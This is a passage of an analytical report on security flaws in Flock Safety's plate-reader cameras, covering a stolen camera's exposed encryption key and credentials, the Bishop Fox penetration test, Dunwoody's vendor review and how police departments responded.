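The new rule could be stronger if Flock's software checks each code against the department's records and rejects entries such as "hehehe", but Flock has not made clear whether it will. Even with that check, an officer could reuse a real case number for a private search, a weakness the EFF described a year earlier.

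Of the examples in this section, the case code requirement would most directly have affected "Flock City PD", which had no cases and so no genuine codes to enter. But Flock announced the rule for its police customers, and it is unclear whether the company's own accounts must follow it. Case codes could also make another careless release of search audits more damaging, because every search in a file might then be traceable to a specific investigation.

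None of the four changes would have stopped the sales demonstrations in Dunwoody, where staff opened live cameras rather than searching records. Nor do the changes restrict what annotators see. A fault like Pflugerville's could also recur, because a department can test its sharing settings only by comparing them with the log of who searched.

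## Software copied from a working camera, September 2026

On September 16, 2026, 404 Media and WIRED published a joint investigation of the files inside a Flock plate reader. Cox (2026) reported in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that a group calling itself stegan0gram had torn the camera down from above a road, stolen it, and copied almost everything in its storage. The hackers needed physical access to the camera, and nobody reported that they had entered Flock's cloud.

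Micah Lee, a security engineer and journalist, analysed the same files in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (2026). According to Lee, the camera very likely came from Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee, Wisconsin. It was probably a Falcon, Flock's older solar-powered model, because the hackers also took solar equipment and the camera's Android version matches the Falcon's.

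Flock had dismissed earlier findings partly because Jon Gaines's camera had never been in service, but the Wauwatosa camera had photographed tens of thousands of cars. Gaines and Benn Jordan had read the files on their cameras without decrypting anything, whereas Flock had encrypted the pictures on the Wauwatosa camera, and the hackers never got into much of its most sensitive storage. That protection did not keep the pictures from a thief, but cameras in service may still be better protected than the ones the researchers bought, as Castaldo had argued.

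### What the camera had recorded

The hackers recovered 27,321 video clips, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Each clip is silent and lasts one or two seconds, so together they run for about 7.5 to 15 hours. The camera also takes separate still pictures at a higher resolution. Some recordings are sharp enough to read a plate, since 404 Media had to black one out in a picture of a motorcycle.

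The other widely reported figure, 1.6 million images, comes from the camera's logs and counts the pictures the camera took, many of which may have been gone by the time of the theft. The logs cover about 21 days, spread over several periods, in which the camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles. Some coverage missed this distinction, including a summary of the Fox Business report *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which stated that the camera had "yielded 1.6 million images". According to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026), the hackers did get some still pictures as well as the video, but the log total doesn't show how many.

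The camera logged around 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on its busiest, according to passages from the investigation in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026). At 3,300 a day, it would have logged 50,200 vehicles in about 15 days, so some of the 21 days must have been quiet or only partly logged.

A typical vehicle triggered about 28 pictures, and some triggered more than 100, whereas Flock had described six to 12 frames. *Хакеры физически вскрыли камеру Flock и достали ключ шифрования* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, says the camera takes rapid bursts at different exposures, so Flock may have counted several exposures as one frame. Flock may also have counted only the pictures worth keeping, because the camera selects and crops useful ones before sending them over the cellular network. Flock's servers apparently read the plates afterwards.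 Somebody who steals a camera would therefore get pictures rather than a searchable list of plates, but could run other plate-reading software on them.

#### How long the recordings stayed there

Flock had previously said that a person with physical access to a camera would "still not be able to gain access to footage", which was wrong about this camera. The company's reason was that the camera held data only briefly after sending it to the cloud. *Federal Insecurity*, an article on Have I Been Flocked, a website critical of the company, quotes the statement.

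If the camera saved one clip for each vehicle, 27,321 clips would cover about six days of its busiest traffic or eight days of typical traffic. This rough estimate is too close to the seven-day limit Flock had advertised to show that the camera exceeded it. Even six days of recordings could show when a person who drives that road every morning leaves home.

The logs also contain more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution pictures when the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots. The storage should not fill up so often if the camera promptly deletes pictures after uploading them. A poor cellular connection could have delayed uploads and caused pictures to pile up, or the camera may have taken more pictures than it could handle. The camera presumably lost some full-resolution pictures, which could matter in an investigation.

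### Detecting people

About 20 apps written by Flock run on the camera, and the software looks for people and bicycles as well as vehicles and plates. When it detects a person, it records their position in the picture and a confidence score. The copied software shows that Flock's camera can pick out people specifically, whereas Jordan's cameras had seemed to react to any movement.

WIRED's analysts ran the detection software on all 27,321 clips, according to Antipov. It found people in 11 of them, or about one in 2,500, and all of those people were on motorcycles. The camera hung over a road where pedestrians rarely came into view, so the result is a poor guide to what a camera beside a pavement or a front door would record. The count also excludes anyone the software failed to detect.

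The investigation found no evidence that the camera was using facial recognition, which tries to identify people rather than just detect them. Another surveillance company has since told police that it wants to add facial recognition to Flock's cameras, according to 404 Media's *Flock* page.

Police can use FreeForm to search for a person by describing the person's clothing, without a name or a face. Flock's servers may match the description to pictures without using the camera's labels, so person detection on a camera does not prove that police can search its pictures for people.

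The plate detector sometimes mistook other things for plates, including bumper stickers, car dealers' plate frames, and an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. These mistakes matter less than misread plates, because the servers can discard a picture of a flag. But if the camera uploads these images, Flock could still receive close-up pictures of a driver's political or religious stickers.

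### Three badly kept secrets

#### The encryption key

In its sheet of answers to critics, Flock Safety said that all customer data from its devices "is encrypted at rest", meaning while in storage. Flock had encrypted the pictures on the Wauwatosa camera but left the key in an unencrypted part of the same storage, and the hackers copied both.

Encryption at rest is meant to protect data when a thief has the storage but not the key. When the key is kept beside the data, encryption would still stop someone who obtained only the encrypted part, but a person who steals a camera gets the key as well and can decrypt the data.

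Storage is harder to protect on a roadside camera than on a phone. A phone can keep its storage locked until its owner enters a passcode, but a camera on a pole has to restart and unlock its storage by itself after its battery runs down. The usual solution is to keep the key in a protected part of the processor that releases it only to the maker's software. This requires a check like Secure Boot.

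The camera could also encrypt each finished picture with a public key, while Flock kept the matching private key in its cloud. A thief would then find nothing on the camera that could decrypt those pictures. The camera couldn't reopen them either, so this would work only for pictures it had finished processing.

#### The shared backend key

Lee found that 19 of the 20 Flock apps on the camera share a piece of code with a key written into it. The key is for one of the backend services that support Flock's cameras. When a camera needs new login details, it sends the service this key and its hardware identifier, and the service appears to send back a login for that camera. Lee presumes that anyone with the key could obtain a login for any Flock camera whose identifier they knew.

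A key like this should prove that the request comes from a particular camera. If every camera has the same key, it proves only that the sender has a copy of Flock's software, and stegan0gram had one. The hardware identifier adds little protection because it isn't meant to be secret, and networked devices often reveal theirs to nearby equipment.

Lee examined only one camera, so he could not confirm that others use the same key, though hard-coded credentials are usually shared across devices. It would be safer to give each camera its own key, stored in protected hardware, so that Flock could block a stolen camera without affecting the rest. This would also make Flock's assurance that "access to one does not provide access to any others" easier to believe.

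#### The readable login

The camera saved its login details from Flock in plain text. It exchanges these details for a temporary pass, which it then uses with Flock's servers. A stolen pass soon stops working, but a thief who also has the login details can get new passes. Someone who had copied the camera's storage might therefore be able to impersonate it from any computer until Flock cancelled its login.

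Lee did not test whether the shared key or the login details worked, and he was unsure whether the login was still active. He warned that using them to connect to Flock's servers without permission would be illegal. His findings therefore show how somebody might get into the servers, but they do not establish that anyone has done so.

#### What a working login would allow

Flock also states in its sheet of answers that no access to its cloud "is possible via a camera". That cannot be literally true, because a camera has to log in to deliver its pictures. What an impostor could do with that login depends on its permissions. If it only allows sending data, an impostor could submit false pictures but not read anyone's records. False pictures would still be a serious problem in a police database, where an alert on a stolen car can lead officers to stop a driver at gunpoint. With broader permissions,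 an impostor might also be able to read settings or records.

Flock could argue that the camera was running newer apps without the shared key. Lee found the key in the copies of the apps that came with the system software, but Android stores later versions of such apps in a separate area, possibly in the part of the storage that stayed encrypted. The login details are harder to explain this way, because the camera had saved them itself.

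Flock built the camera's system software on June 5, 2025, a month after its first security alert acknowledged hard-coded credentials in its devices. A month may have been too short to remove them all. How outdated the software was depends on when the hackers took it. In the summer of 2025 it would have been nearly new, but by 2026 the camera would have gone months without a full system update.

### The dispute over Android 8.1

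Flock built the system software in 2025 on Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. The software's security patch level is June 5, 2018. Its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is version 3.18.71, also from 2017. The kernel's developers issued 69 more releases with fixes for that series, ending with version 3.18.140 in May 2019.

Lee concluded that the camera was missing eight years of Android security updates. He gave two examples of publicly known flaws that probably affected it. One is in the software that controls the Qualcomm graphics processor, and its fix dates from May 2021. The other is in the kernel's handling of network connections, and its fix dates from December 2018. Either could give root access to a program with few privileges. An attacker would first have to get a program onto the camera, perhaps through one of the flaws Gaines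 had found. Lee could not test his examples because he had the files but not the camera.

Flock says it writes its own fixes. In March 2026 Castaldo promised that the company would continue to backport "any necessary security patches" (adapt newer fixes to the old software) and send them to cameras at no charge. In September, after testers hired by Flock had listed Android 8.1 on the first Falcons as a medium-severity problem, he wrote that the company had considered replacing the hardware and decided it wasn't necessary. He argued that the company doesn't depend on an outside supplier to keep the cameras secure, because Android is open source and Flock's engineers know this version well.

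This argument is reasonable for the parts of the system whose source code Flock has, since other companies also maintain old software for years after its original developers stop supporting it. It is weaker for any parts that Qualcomm supplies without source code, because Flock would need Qualcomm's help to fix them. Chip makers often supply cellular modem software this way.

#### What the patch level shows

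Google publishes Android's security fixes in monthly bulletins. The patch level is a date that a manufacturer puts in its software to declare that the software includes all relevant fixes through that date. If Flock had added dozens of later fixes but left out one from July 2018, the correct patch level would still be June 2018.

The date is therefore a minimum. Flock did not claim to have included every later fix, but it may have included some. Lee went too far when he treated the date as proof that the camera had missed all the updates since 2018. The kernel's version number has the same limitation, because engineers usually don't change it when they backport a fix.

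The build date doesn't settle the matter either. Flock compiled the kernel as well as the rest of the system on June 5, 2025, so it had an opportunity to add fixes, but it could also have recompiled the old code unchanged. Better evidence would have to differ according to whether Flock had done the work:

| Evidence | If Flock had backported the fixes | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Patch level | June 2018, unless Flock had included every later fix | June 2018 |
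| Kernel version | Probably still 3.18.71 | 3.18.71 |
| Build date | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Kernel code affected by a known flaw | Corrected code | Old code |
| Safe test of a known flaw on a camera | The attack fails | The attack works |

The copied files should be enough to compare the kernel code. An analyst could choose a flaw, find the part of the kernel that its fix changed, and check whether Flock's version has the old or the corrected instructions. Lee's two examples would be a good start, and checking a few dozen serious flaws would give a fair idea of how thoroughly Flock had fixed them. The comparison would need care because Flock may have removed some of the vulnerable functions instead of fixing them.

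Flock could answer more quickly by publishing a list of the flaws it has fixed, with the software version that contains each fix. Castaldo named none of these flaws in his two posts, but he wrote that Flock had sent these cameras a "hardened, custom firmware update". If Flock sent it after June 2025, the Wauwatosa files are too old to show what it fixed.

Flock's customers can check current cameras legally. Castaldo invited them to contact the company if they want to conduct their own authorised security assessments. A police department could ask Flock for a camera with current software and hire a tester to try a selection of flaws discovered since 2018.

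Until somebody does this, Lee's suspicion is more convincing than Flock's assurance. The hired testers could read Flock's source code and still reported the operating system as a problem, although they may have objected to its age rather than to particular missing fixes. Backporting years of fixes is also a lot of work, and a company that had done it could easily embarrass its critics by publishing a list of them.

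### Flock's response and later developments

Flock told 404 Media and WIRED that it had received no report through its vulnerability disclosure process and did not have enough detail to assess the claims. It invited the hackers to submit their technical findings. It also warned that removing or tampering with its cameras without permission is illegal.

The complaint about disclosure is fair. The hackers said they published details of their method hoping others would copy it, which does little to protect the drivers in the pictures. A private warning would have given Flock time to cancel the keys first. But once Lee had published his analysis, Flock could check the most serious claims without a formal report, because the shared key was in its own code.

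A former Secret Service cybercrime expert told Fox Business that the hackers had not breached Flock's cloud network, according to Sinkewicz. The summary on a Milwaukee station's copy of the report, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, says only that the wider cloud did not appear compromised. Nothing in the published findings points to a cloud breach, but the summary's more cautious wording is better because only someone with access to Flock's server logs could check whether anyone had used the camera's login details.

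On September 22, six days after the investigation appeared, Flock acknowledged that people who illicitly obtained older plate readers had been able to access the "limited number of images" stored on them. Castaldo did not mention stegan0gram, but he said Flock had added Secure Boot to these devices and that this solved the problem. Secure Boot checks software but does not encrypt anything, so a fix would also require moving the encryption key out of the readable storage. Castaldo did not say whether Flock had done this or replaced the shared backend key.

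Wauwatosa's police continued to defend the cameras, crediting them with helping to find a suspect in the sexual assault of a child, according to WVBO-FM's *Wisconsin police department credits Flock for helping solve serious crime* (2026). WVBO-FM's *Wisconsin police investigate Flock camera theft* (2026) reported that somebody stole another Flock camera in Watertown, Wisconsin, on September 24 and that police were investigating. The theft may have been unrelated to stegan0gram, since people across the country had been tearing down Flock's cameras. By late November, 404 Media had run no headline about an arrest in the stegan0gram case.

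## What the company's own hired testers found, January to September 2026

Early in 2026, Flock paid the security company Bishop Fox to attack its products with full access to their source code. Outside researchers had to work with second-hand cameras, a stolen one and web pages that Flock had left open. Flock published a summary of Bishop Fox's results on September 22.

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They often start with no more information than a stranger would have, and spend much of their time working out how the system functions. Flock's test was "open box", meaning the testers could also read the source code and study the system's design. They could search all of Flock's software for hard-coded credentials, or follow a request through the code to see whether the software checks the user's permission. An open box test usually finds more in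 the same time, including flaws that an outsider might never notice.

No test can show that a system has no other flaws. Bishop Fox (2023) described its task for an earlier client as finding security issues "within the designated time and scope", and later software updates can introduce new flaws. Penetration testers don't normally look for past intruders. They also wouldn't have caught the DEA agents who used detectives' passwords or the sales staff who watched cameras in Dunwoody, because they all logged in through working accounts.

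### Why Flock hired Bishop Fox

Flock Safety (2026) announced the test in a press release on February 2, three weeks after it began. A week later, Castaldo (2026) wrote in *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data* that police and communities deserved to know that professionals had tried to break the platform. Part of the post reads like an answer to Benn Jordan and Jon Gaines, though Castaldo did not mention them. He wrote that anyone can point out a crack in a bridge, but it takes licensed engineers to determine whether the crack is dangerous.

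Castaldo's conditions for giving testers access to Flock's systems include recognised credentials, liability insurance, an outside audit of the testing firm, fingerprint checks and a non-disclosure agreement. These precautions are sensible for a live police database, where a careless tester could corrupt evidence, but less so for a plate reader that sits on a workbench and holds no customer data. They also rule out most independent researchers, whom Castaldo invited to report flaws through Flock's disclosure programme instead.

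In March 2024 the ACLU urged communities to reject surveillance products whose makers don't allow independent evaluation and gave Flock as an example, according to IPVM, a security equipment trade publication. The Bishop Fox test partly addresses that complaint, although Flock chose the evaluator.

### The results

The testing ran for 75 days, from January 12 to March 27, 2026. It covered plate readers, pan-tilt-zoom cameras, gunshot detectors, compute boxes, Flock's main software products, its phone apps, its Amazon cloud and all of its source code. Castaldo did not say how many testers took part or how many hours they worked, so it is hard to judge how thorough they could have been.

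They found 36 issues. According to Castaldo's summary, Flock had fixed 24 of them by September 22 and Bishop Fox had confirmed the fixes, but his figures for each grade don't match those totals:

| Severity | Found | Fully fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the grades | 28 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
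| Flock's stated total | 36 | 24 | not given | not given |

Eight issues have no grade, and the list contains one more fix than it should. Flock has not publicly explained either discrepancy. The full report may explain them, but only customers can download it.

The eight missing issues may belong to a grade below "low". Many testing firms use an "informational" grade for bad practices that are not exploitable by themselves. Trail of Bits' *DragonFly2* (2023), a security review of an open-source file distribution system, lists 19 issues, including five informational and four "undetermined". Castaldo wrote that some of Flock's remaining issues were "nominal risks" that the company had decided to monitor, which would fit an informational grade.

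The extra fix may be one that Bishop Fox had not yet confirmed. Castaldo described the critical and high fixes as independently verified, but called the medium and low ones only "remediated". If Flock had made 25 fixes and Bishop Fox had confirmed 24, both figures would be correct. The other 12 issues would then be the eight without a grade, the two partly fixed, the unconfirmed fix and the outdated Android 8.1 on the first Falcons, which Flock has decided to keep. This explanation accounts for every issue, but it is only a guess.

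One "issue" can also cover flaws in several places. In its 2023 letter, Bishop Fox reported three vulnerabilities with 21 instances. If Bishop Fox counted Flock's issues the same way, one issue might be a password repeated in many apps.

A quarter of Flock's 36 issues were high or critical. *What 890 security engagements actually find*, in which another testing firm, AppSec Labs, analyzes its own work, reports a share of 15.7% across 6,643 findings. The comparison is rough because firms grade differently, and testers covering a very large system may concentrate on the most serious problems. The total of 36 is not alarming for a test this broad. AppSec Labs' typical project produced only five findings, but few of those projects can have covered a company's entire range of hardware and software.

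### Comparison with the "low severity" findings

In March 2026, when the testing ended, Castaldo still described all the flaws that outside researchers had found as low severity. Bishop Fox rated 25 of its 28 graded findings above low. That alone doesn't prove him wrong, because Bishop Fox had access to the cloud and the source code and may have found different flaws.

The ratings can be compared directly only for the Android 8.1 finding. Castaldo wrote that it is the same general issue that an independent researcher identified in 2025. Bishop Fox rated it medium, so Flock's own testers judged at least one of the problems raised by outsiders to be more serious than Flock had told the public.

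Castaldo wrote that Flock had fixed another of the test's findings by adding Secure Boot to its older plate readers, and that this also fixed a publicly reported vulnerability. He did not give Bishop Fox's severity rating for the finding. If the rating was low, his description from March holds up for that flaw, but a high rating would badly undermine it.

The findings are secret, so little else can be compared. Castaldo did not name the rating scale, so Bishop Fox's "high" may not correspond to a CVSS score of 7.0 or more. It is also unclear whether any of the nine most serious findings were among the 51 in Gaines's white paper. *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (Van Pelt, 2026) describes the two critical findings as cloud vulnerabilities, but Flock did not specify in its summary which products they affected.

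It is also unclear whether an outsider could have exploited them. Castaldo wrote that the two partly fixed medium findings are of no use to an attacker who doesn't already have access to Flock's environment, but he didn't say the same about the critical and high ones. Those may have required inside access too, though he could easily have said so.

### What Secure Boot does

Castaldo claimed that Secure Boot solves the problem of thieves getting pictures out of older plate readers. Flock uses Android's version, called Verified Boot. In a full implementation, a camera starts up like this:

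1. The processor runs a small program that is permanently built into the chip. The chip also holds a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key.
2. This program checks the digital signature on the bootloader, the software that starts the operating system. Only the holder of the manufacturer's private key can create a valid signature, and any change to the bootloader makes the signature invalid.
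3. The bootloader checks the core of Android and the system files in the same way.
4. If every check succeeds, the camera starts normally. If one fails, the camera refuses to run the altered software.

These checks control which software the camera runs. They don't control who can read its storage, so whether they protect the pictures depends on the attack:

| Attack | Would Secure Boot stop it? |
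|---|---|
| Replacing the operating system with an altered version | Yes |
| Altering system files and restarting the camera | Yes |
| Installing an older signed version with known flaws | Only if the camera also rejects old versions |
| Using a debugging function that Flock's signed software leaves open | No |
| Reading the storage with other equipment | No |

In the last case the camera's software never runs, so nothing checks it. So Secure Boot alone would not have protected the pictures on the Wauwatosa camera, which kept its encryption key in the same storage.

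Castaldo's claim could still be true if Flock also moved the key into a protected part of the processor, but he did not mention such a change. That design would need Secure Boot, because without it a thief could load different software and use it to request the key.

Flock would also have to disable the debugging functions that Gaines found, because an intruder could otherwise use them to copy pictures over Wi-Fi from a camera that had passed every check. The first check must be built into the chip, or an attacker could replace the program that performs it. The update has to reach every older camera in service, and it would not protect pictures that thieves have already copied.

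Bishop Fox may have tested all this. In his February post, Castaldo said he expected a testing firm to know techniques including "chip-off extraction", which means removing a memory chip and reading it directly. A customer who has the retest report could check whether the testers tried this on an updated Falcon and whether they recovered any pictures. If the fix works, Flock could publish that result without helping attackers.

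Van Pelt reported on October 3 that Flock had not updated the public CVE entries to reflect the Secure Boot fix. The entry on missing Secure Boot covers only the Bravo compute box, so Castaldo's post also suggests that the older plate readers had lacked it. Castaldo did not say whether the Bravo has it now. Flock could easily publish these details now that it assigns its own CVE numbers.

### How far to trust the test

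Bishop Fox has a strong reputation to protect. According to Castaldo, it has tested more than a quarter of the 100 largest American companies, and people across the industry use its free tools. It also checked Flock's repairs itself. Flock published some unflattering results, including two critical findings and an operating system it has chosen not to replace. Flock offers the full report and the retest report to its customers, who include more than 5,000 police agencies. Any of them could notice if the summary misrepresented the report, so outright lying would be risky.

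Castaldo also had little reason to hide the flaws, because he had inherited most of them. Flock Safety (2025) announced his appointment on December 8, five weeks before the testing began.

However, he went too far in writing that Bishop Fox has "no incentive to produce favorable results". Flock pays for the test, plans to commission one every year and can choose a different firm next time. A bigger problem is that Flock wrote the only public account of the test and decided what to include, so the account could mislead even if every statement in it is true. Flock's post contains no statement from Bishop Fox, although the firm has written short public letters about its tests for at least one other client. Trail of Bits lists the title of every finding in its DragonFly2 review. A vendor that wanted to keep technical details from attackers could still publish the titles once it had fixed the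 flaws.

The speed of the repairs is also hard to check. Flock told one city that it had deadlines of 15 and 30 days for fixing vulnerabilities, but nearly six months after the testing ended, two medium-severity findings were only partly fixed. The deadlines may apply only to more serious flaws. Flock said it fixed the seven high-severity findings before Bishop Fox finalised its report, but gave no date for either the fixes or the report.

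#### Whether anyone had already used the flaws

Castaldo wrote that no one outside Flock had gotten into customers' data or systems through any of the flaws found. Flock could know this only by searching its old logs for signs that someone had used each flaw, and he did not describe such a search.

An incident that became public the same day gives some reason for doubt. In November 2025 Joshua Michael, the researcher who downloaded Flock's device records, told Flock about an exposed key to an outside mapping service. Flock removed the weakness in December and saw no sign that anyone had taken data. On September 22, 2026, a website published the names, types and locations of customers' devices. Flock then told customers, in a notice that van Pelt quotes, that the person who reported the key had also used it to copy the data. The company said no plate images or video were exposed. On September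 25, Flock's lawyers sent Michael a demand letter accusing him of unlawfully accessing its system.

Van Pelt argues that either Flock and Bishop Fox both missed the copying or Flock knew about it and published a deliberately misleading summary. He is too hard on Bishop Fox. Flock had closed the hole before the testers arrived, and they were hired to find weaknesses, not to look for past downloads. There is also no evidence that Flock knew about the copying when it wrote the summary. His criticism of Flock's monitoring is much stronger, because the company knew exactly which key to look for and still found no misuse. Flock may also have been wrong about some of the 36 findings.

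### What Flock's certifications cover

Flock has long used certifications to reassure customers. Security Systems News' *Flock Safety engages Bishop Fox to bolster cybersecurity for public safety platform* lists three standards that the company cited when it announced the test:

- For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor checks whether a company followed its own security controls over a period of months. Flock's covers security and availability. SOC 2 also has optional criteria for confidentiality and privacy, which the announcement did not mention.
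- ISO 27001 is a standard for how a company manages information security. A certified company has a process for finding and handling risks, but its products may still have serious flaws.
- The FBI's CJIS policy sets rules for protecting criminal justice data. Van Pelt, in *Flock CEO Claims Watching the Watchers is Unfair and One-Sided*, points out that a company's claim to be "CJIS compliant" is different from verification by the FBI. Have I Been Flocked reports that Flock certified its compliance months after publishing its May 2025 alert about hard-coded credentials.

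These standards are useful because a company without regular audits would probably be worse at controlling staff access or recovering from a failure. But they are poor evidence that a particular camera is secure. Flock was citing them while Bishop Fox was finding nine critical and high-severity flaws.

Flock has also presented security standards and laws misleadingly. In *Flock Safety*, an October 2025 presentation, the company told Houston officials that it stores all data with "end-to-end encryption including" a list of standards and laws, none of which is a form of encryption. One is a medical privacy law, and another is a defence law that restricts the use of some Chinese equipment. End-to-end encryption normally means that only the sender and the recipient can read the data, but Flock's servers have to read plates to compare them with police lists.

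### Dunwoody's review

Dunwoody, the Atlanta suburb where Flock's staff had accessed cameras in a community centre, carried out its own review of Flock's security in early 2026. The city council was considering a $15,000 contract for Flock911, which lets officers listen to emergency calls as they come in. In February the council postponed the vote and asked the city's technology department to do the review.

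Ginger LePage, Dunwoody's technology director, presented the *Dunwoody IT Security Assessment of Flock Safety* (LePage, 2026) on March 23. She said her department had reviewed information and conducted interviews over the previous month. It scored Flock and the local police on dozens of questions, from green for "minimal risk" to red for failing to meet expectations, and recommended that the city keep using Flock.

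Flock influenced the scores heavily because the department often accepted its answers without proof. The detailed table from the City of Dunwoody has 52 questions about the company, with the following scores:

| Score | Questions | Marked "no evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 35 | 18 |
| Yellow | 12 | 6 |
| Amber | 3 | 0 |
| Red | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the green scores thus rested on claims that Flock had not backed up. The city asked Flock's security leadership for a written statement that there were no hidden "backdoor" accounts, did not get one in the form it had requested, and still gave a green score. It gave another green score for penetration tests, although it hadn't had time to read the reports in Flock's customer portal. Those reports must have covered earlier tests, since Bishop Fox was still working.

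The scores were also inconsistent. The department scored Flock green for enforcing MFA, but yellow in the police half of the table because MFA was optional. LePage's slides for residents gave the city's retention period for plate records as 180 days in one answer and 30 days in another. City staff couldn't check which was correct because Flock controlled the setting and they couldn't see it.

LePage cited Flock's "numerous security certifications" as one reason to accept the risk. Her list included a VPAT, a form describing how accessible a product is to people with disabilities. The SOC 2 report Flock supplied had recently expired, but the department considered it sufficient.

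However, the department gave Flock a red score in its review for breach history, because the company had reported no breaches in three years and left out the widely publicised camera exposure of December 2025. The department also gave a red score for how Flock deletes data and keeps backups, and recorded the missing evidence openly enough for residents to notice.

Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, disputed the word "breach" at the council meeting, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody Flock contract deferred again over security and legal concerns* (2026). He compared Jordan's work on a plate reader to hacking one iPhone, which would not be a breach of Apple. The comparison is reasonable for a single device, but less so if that device contains credentials that work on others. Haley blamed the open video cameras on a "misconfiguration" by Verizon that had let "someone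 on the dark web" watch, although Jordan had found them on the ordinary web.

Jordan offered to pay an independent contractor to audit Dunwoody's surveillance systems, but the city had not accepted by the March meeting. The council postponed the contract again that night so that lawyers could rewrite the city's main agreement with Flock. In April it approved the new terms unanimously, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). The agreement requires Flock to tell the city about any security breach, Atlanta Community Press Collective reported. The city's lawyer had promised that the agreement would also define "breach".

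## How police departments, cities and lawmakers responded, to December 2026

On December 8, 2025, Garrett Langley emailed police customers under the subject line "Fact Check: No Hack. We will never stop fighting for you." The best-known copy went to Jim Williams, police chief of Staunton, Virginia. Langley wrote that Flock "has never been hacked. Ever." and that the company and its police partners were "under coordinated attack" by activist groups. The email was probably a mass mailing, since it came from a no-reply address and opened with a greeting to the "VA - Staunton PD Team", and the ACLU also wrote of more than one recipient. Langley's claim about hacking was wrong, because Flock had disclosed eight weeks earlier that attackers had used a sales tool to get into its customer database.

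Engadget presented Langley's words about activists as Flock's answer to security researchers, including Benn Jordan. That is a fair reading of part of the email, because Langley complained that the activists were now "producing YouTube videos with misleading headlines", and Jordan had released his video about hacking the cameras a few weeks before. But Langley named no researchers, and he was just as angry about people who request public records. He also wrote the email two weeks before the discovery of the open Condor cameras became public. Readers could easily think he was responding to that discovery, because Engadget quoted him after describing it and WPTV used the same passage in its report on the cameras.

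Williams replied on December 12 that he did not believe they were under attack. He wrote that local citizens were worried about surveillance and had a right to answers from him and the city's leaders, Graham reported in *Staunton to cancel Flock Safety camera contract*. According to van Pelt, Williams ended by saying he trusted Flock to keep supplying "state-of-the-art" systems, so he was apparently not planning to drop the company.

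Staunton cancelled its contract for six plate readers on December 19, according to Augusta Free Press' *Staunton police*. In its statement, the city credited the cameras with numerous successes but said that Langley's "narrative does not reflect the city's values". Williams later attributed the cancellation to a disagreement in philosophy with Langley, as Graham reported in *Staunton Police Chief*. Neither explanation mentioned a security flaw. Flock then missed a removal date, and the cameras were still up nearly eight weeks after the cancellation, according to Augusta Free Press' *Not so fast*.

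### What police told residents about security

After the open video feeds became public, WPTV asked police departments and local governments in its part of Florida whether strangers had been able to watch their cameras. Only the Vero Beach police said they had Condors. They said they were not involved and that each camera cost $3,000, but did not answer questions about how they vet Flock's cybersecurity. Every other municipality declined to say whether it used the cameras or had been affected by the exposure.

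Vero Beach's answer may well be correct, since Flock said it had notified the affected customers. But a department that assumes it is unaffected because it received no notice is trusting Flock to have found every exposed camera. The other municipalities may have wanted to hide their camera locations from vandals, though they could have said whether they were affected without revealing them.

Some police passed on Flock's answers almost unchanged. In March 2026 Don Butler, the police chief at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, asked the company how it shares the college's data, because a resident had asked him. Chris Colwell, the Flock vice president who had explained the open cameras to police, sent a list of questions with scripted answers, according to Royal Examiner's *Inside Virginia’s City Halls, Concerns, Confusion Rise with Flock Surveillance Protests*. In one answer, Flock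 denied that anyone had breached it and said the recent concerns did not result from a hack of its platform or cloud. Colwell told Butler he could forward the email "as-is". The list did not directly answer Butler's question.

A college spokesperson defended the exchange as standard, saying Flock's experts know the technology best. Asking Flock is reasonable when the question is how a camera works, but it is a poor way to find out whether the company has had a security failure, because Flock has an interest in the answer. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told the same reporters that police vetting often consists of reading the vendor's marketing and talking to another department that uses plate readers.

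On February 24, 2026, the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, gave their city council more detail in *Flock ALPR Use in the City of Fort Collins* (Swoboda, Yeager and McCambridge, 2026). In it, the department's chief and two of his deputies wrote that the cameras have no public internet address and that AES-256, a strong form of encryption, protects the data stored on them. They also wrote that Flock turns MFA on by default, and cited Bishop Fox's security testing for Flock, which was not yet finished.

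The slides' assurance about internet addresses did not hold for the Condor cameras that had been open on the internet two months earlier, although Fort Collins had plate readers rather than Condors. The statement about encryption was also incomplete, though a council member reading it would have had no reason to notice. The camera that hackers took apart later that year had encrypted pictures, but the key was in the same storage.

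### The police case for the cameras

Police value the cameras mainly because they save time when somebody is in danger or a suspect is getting away. Swoboda and colleagues describe the system as a "pointer" to where officers should look. An alert alone does not justify a stop, and officers must check the plate themselves because the cameras read only about 93% of plates correctly.

In one of their examples, a man kidnapped a woman at gunpoint, and officers used the plate readers to learn that his vehicle had left the city and in which direction. A neighbouring agency found the vehicle, and the woman was safe. In another, an alert in the nearby town of Wellington led police to a 13-year-old girl whom an armed man had taken from her home in Utah. The cameras also helped Fort Collins officers arrest a man wanted on five counts of sexual assault, after a two-month manhunt in Wyoming. These cases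 are good evidence that plate readers can help when police need to find a vehicle quickly, though police might have found some of these vehicles by other means.

The best figure in the presentation comes from Aurora, another Colorado city, where a police unit that investigates gun violence said technology including Flock had solved or significantly helped with 40% of its cases. The figure covers only that unit, and it doesn't separate Flock from other technology or cases solved from cases helped. Flock told Axios that its cameras nationally helped with about 1 million investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people, but "helped" could mean anything from identifying a killer to ruling out one car.

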